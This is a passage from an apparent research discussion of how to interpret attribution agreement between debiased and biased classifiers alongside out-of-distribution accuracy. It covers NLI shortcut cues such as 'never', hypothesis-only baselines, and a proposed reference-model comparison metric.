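Evidence agreement is most useful alongside accuracy on ordinary and out-of-distribution tests. In the table, "high" agreement means the debiased model's evidence is about as similar to the biased model's as the ordinary model's is, and "low" means it is clearly less similar. "Good" means the debiased model is clearly more accurate than the ordinary model on the out-of-distribution test.

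| Agreement with the biased model | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Most likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | Debiasing reduced reliance on the cue, including where the cue is right | Whether the model now uses a second cue that the test leaves intact |
| Low | Poor | The model moved to another cue or lost useful evidence | Accuracy on ordinary test data, and interventions on other cues |
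| High | Good | The model learned exceptions to the cue, or the cue word is also legitimate evidence | Whether rewording the cue lowers the margin |
| High | Poor | Debiasing changed little | Whether the biased model learned the cue in the first place |

The second row is the easiest to mistake for a success when the similarity score is low. It includes the model from Ravichander and colleagues' pronoun task that swapped the targeted cue for a hidden one.

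Accuracy on ordinary test data helps distinguish between the two explanations in that row. If it falls sharply, as it did for InferSent after debiased focal loss, the model has probably lost useful evidence. If it barely changes while out-of-distribution accuracy remains poor, the model is more likely relying on another cue, since cues still work on ordinary data.

High agreement with good out-of-distribution accuracy is harder to interpret, because a model could produce both without comparing the sentences properly. A model that uses "never" by default and has learned the exceptions would do well on tests designed to break the negation cue but still rely on "never" in most contradictions. Researchers can distinguish this model from one that does compare the sentences properly by rewording the hypothesis without "never".

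The results also depend on which cue each measurement concerns, so a debiased model could improve on HANS, which tests word overlap, without becoming less similar to a hypothesis-only model.

### Whether low agreement is desirable

The case for preferring low agreement is strongest when the biased model sees only part of the input. If a full model relies on the same few words as a hypothesis-only model and gives the premise little weight, it would probably give the same answer with a different premise. Debiasing is meant to reduce that pattern, even on examples where the pattern gives the right label.

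The objection is that a biased model can use legitimate evidence. Mathew gives the premise "A person is sleeping" with the hypothesis "A person is awake." TinyBERT receives both sentences and might label the pair a contradiction because "sleeping" and "awake" are opposites, as a person would. A debiased model that used different evidence here would have to rely on something less relevant. Even a hypothesis-only model can give more weight to the right words, as it does with "never" in the pair about Jobs.

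*Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* concludes that whether an example is biased depends on how the model treats it. The same applies to evidence. Relying on the word "never" is a strength when the model also takes the premise into account, and a fault only when it ignores the relevant part of the premise. Average agreement with the biased model can't distinguish these cases, so minimising it would be a mistake.

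In the study of celebrity photographs, the correlation fell below zero, which meant the hair classifier was giving less importance to the regions associated with gender than expected from the balanced network's ranking. Lowering the correlation further wouldn't make it a better hair classifier, because some of those regions may contain hair.

A better target is the evidence of a model trained on data in which the cue doesn't predict the label. Achara and colleagues use their balanced network as this kind of reference, although they don't assume that it is free of shortcuts. With r as the reference model's attributions, researchers could also calculate

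Δ_ref = average over the shared correct examples of [ cos(r, d) − cos(r, o) ].

A negative Δ with a positive Δ_ref would mean that debiasing moved the model away from the biased model's evidence and towards the reference model's. If both are negative, the model has moved away from both, perhaps to a hidden cue. This comparison is feasible for artificial datasets and for images with labelled backgrounds. MNLI has no version known to be free of cues, so there the interventions have to show instead that the answer depends on the premise and stays the same when the cue is reworded.
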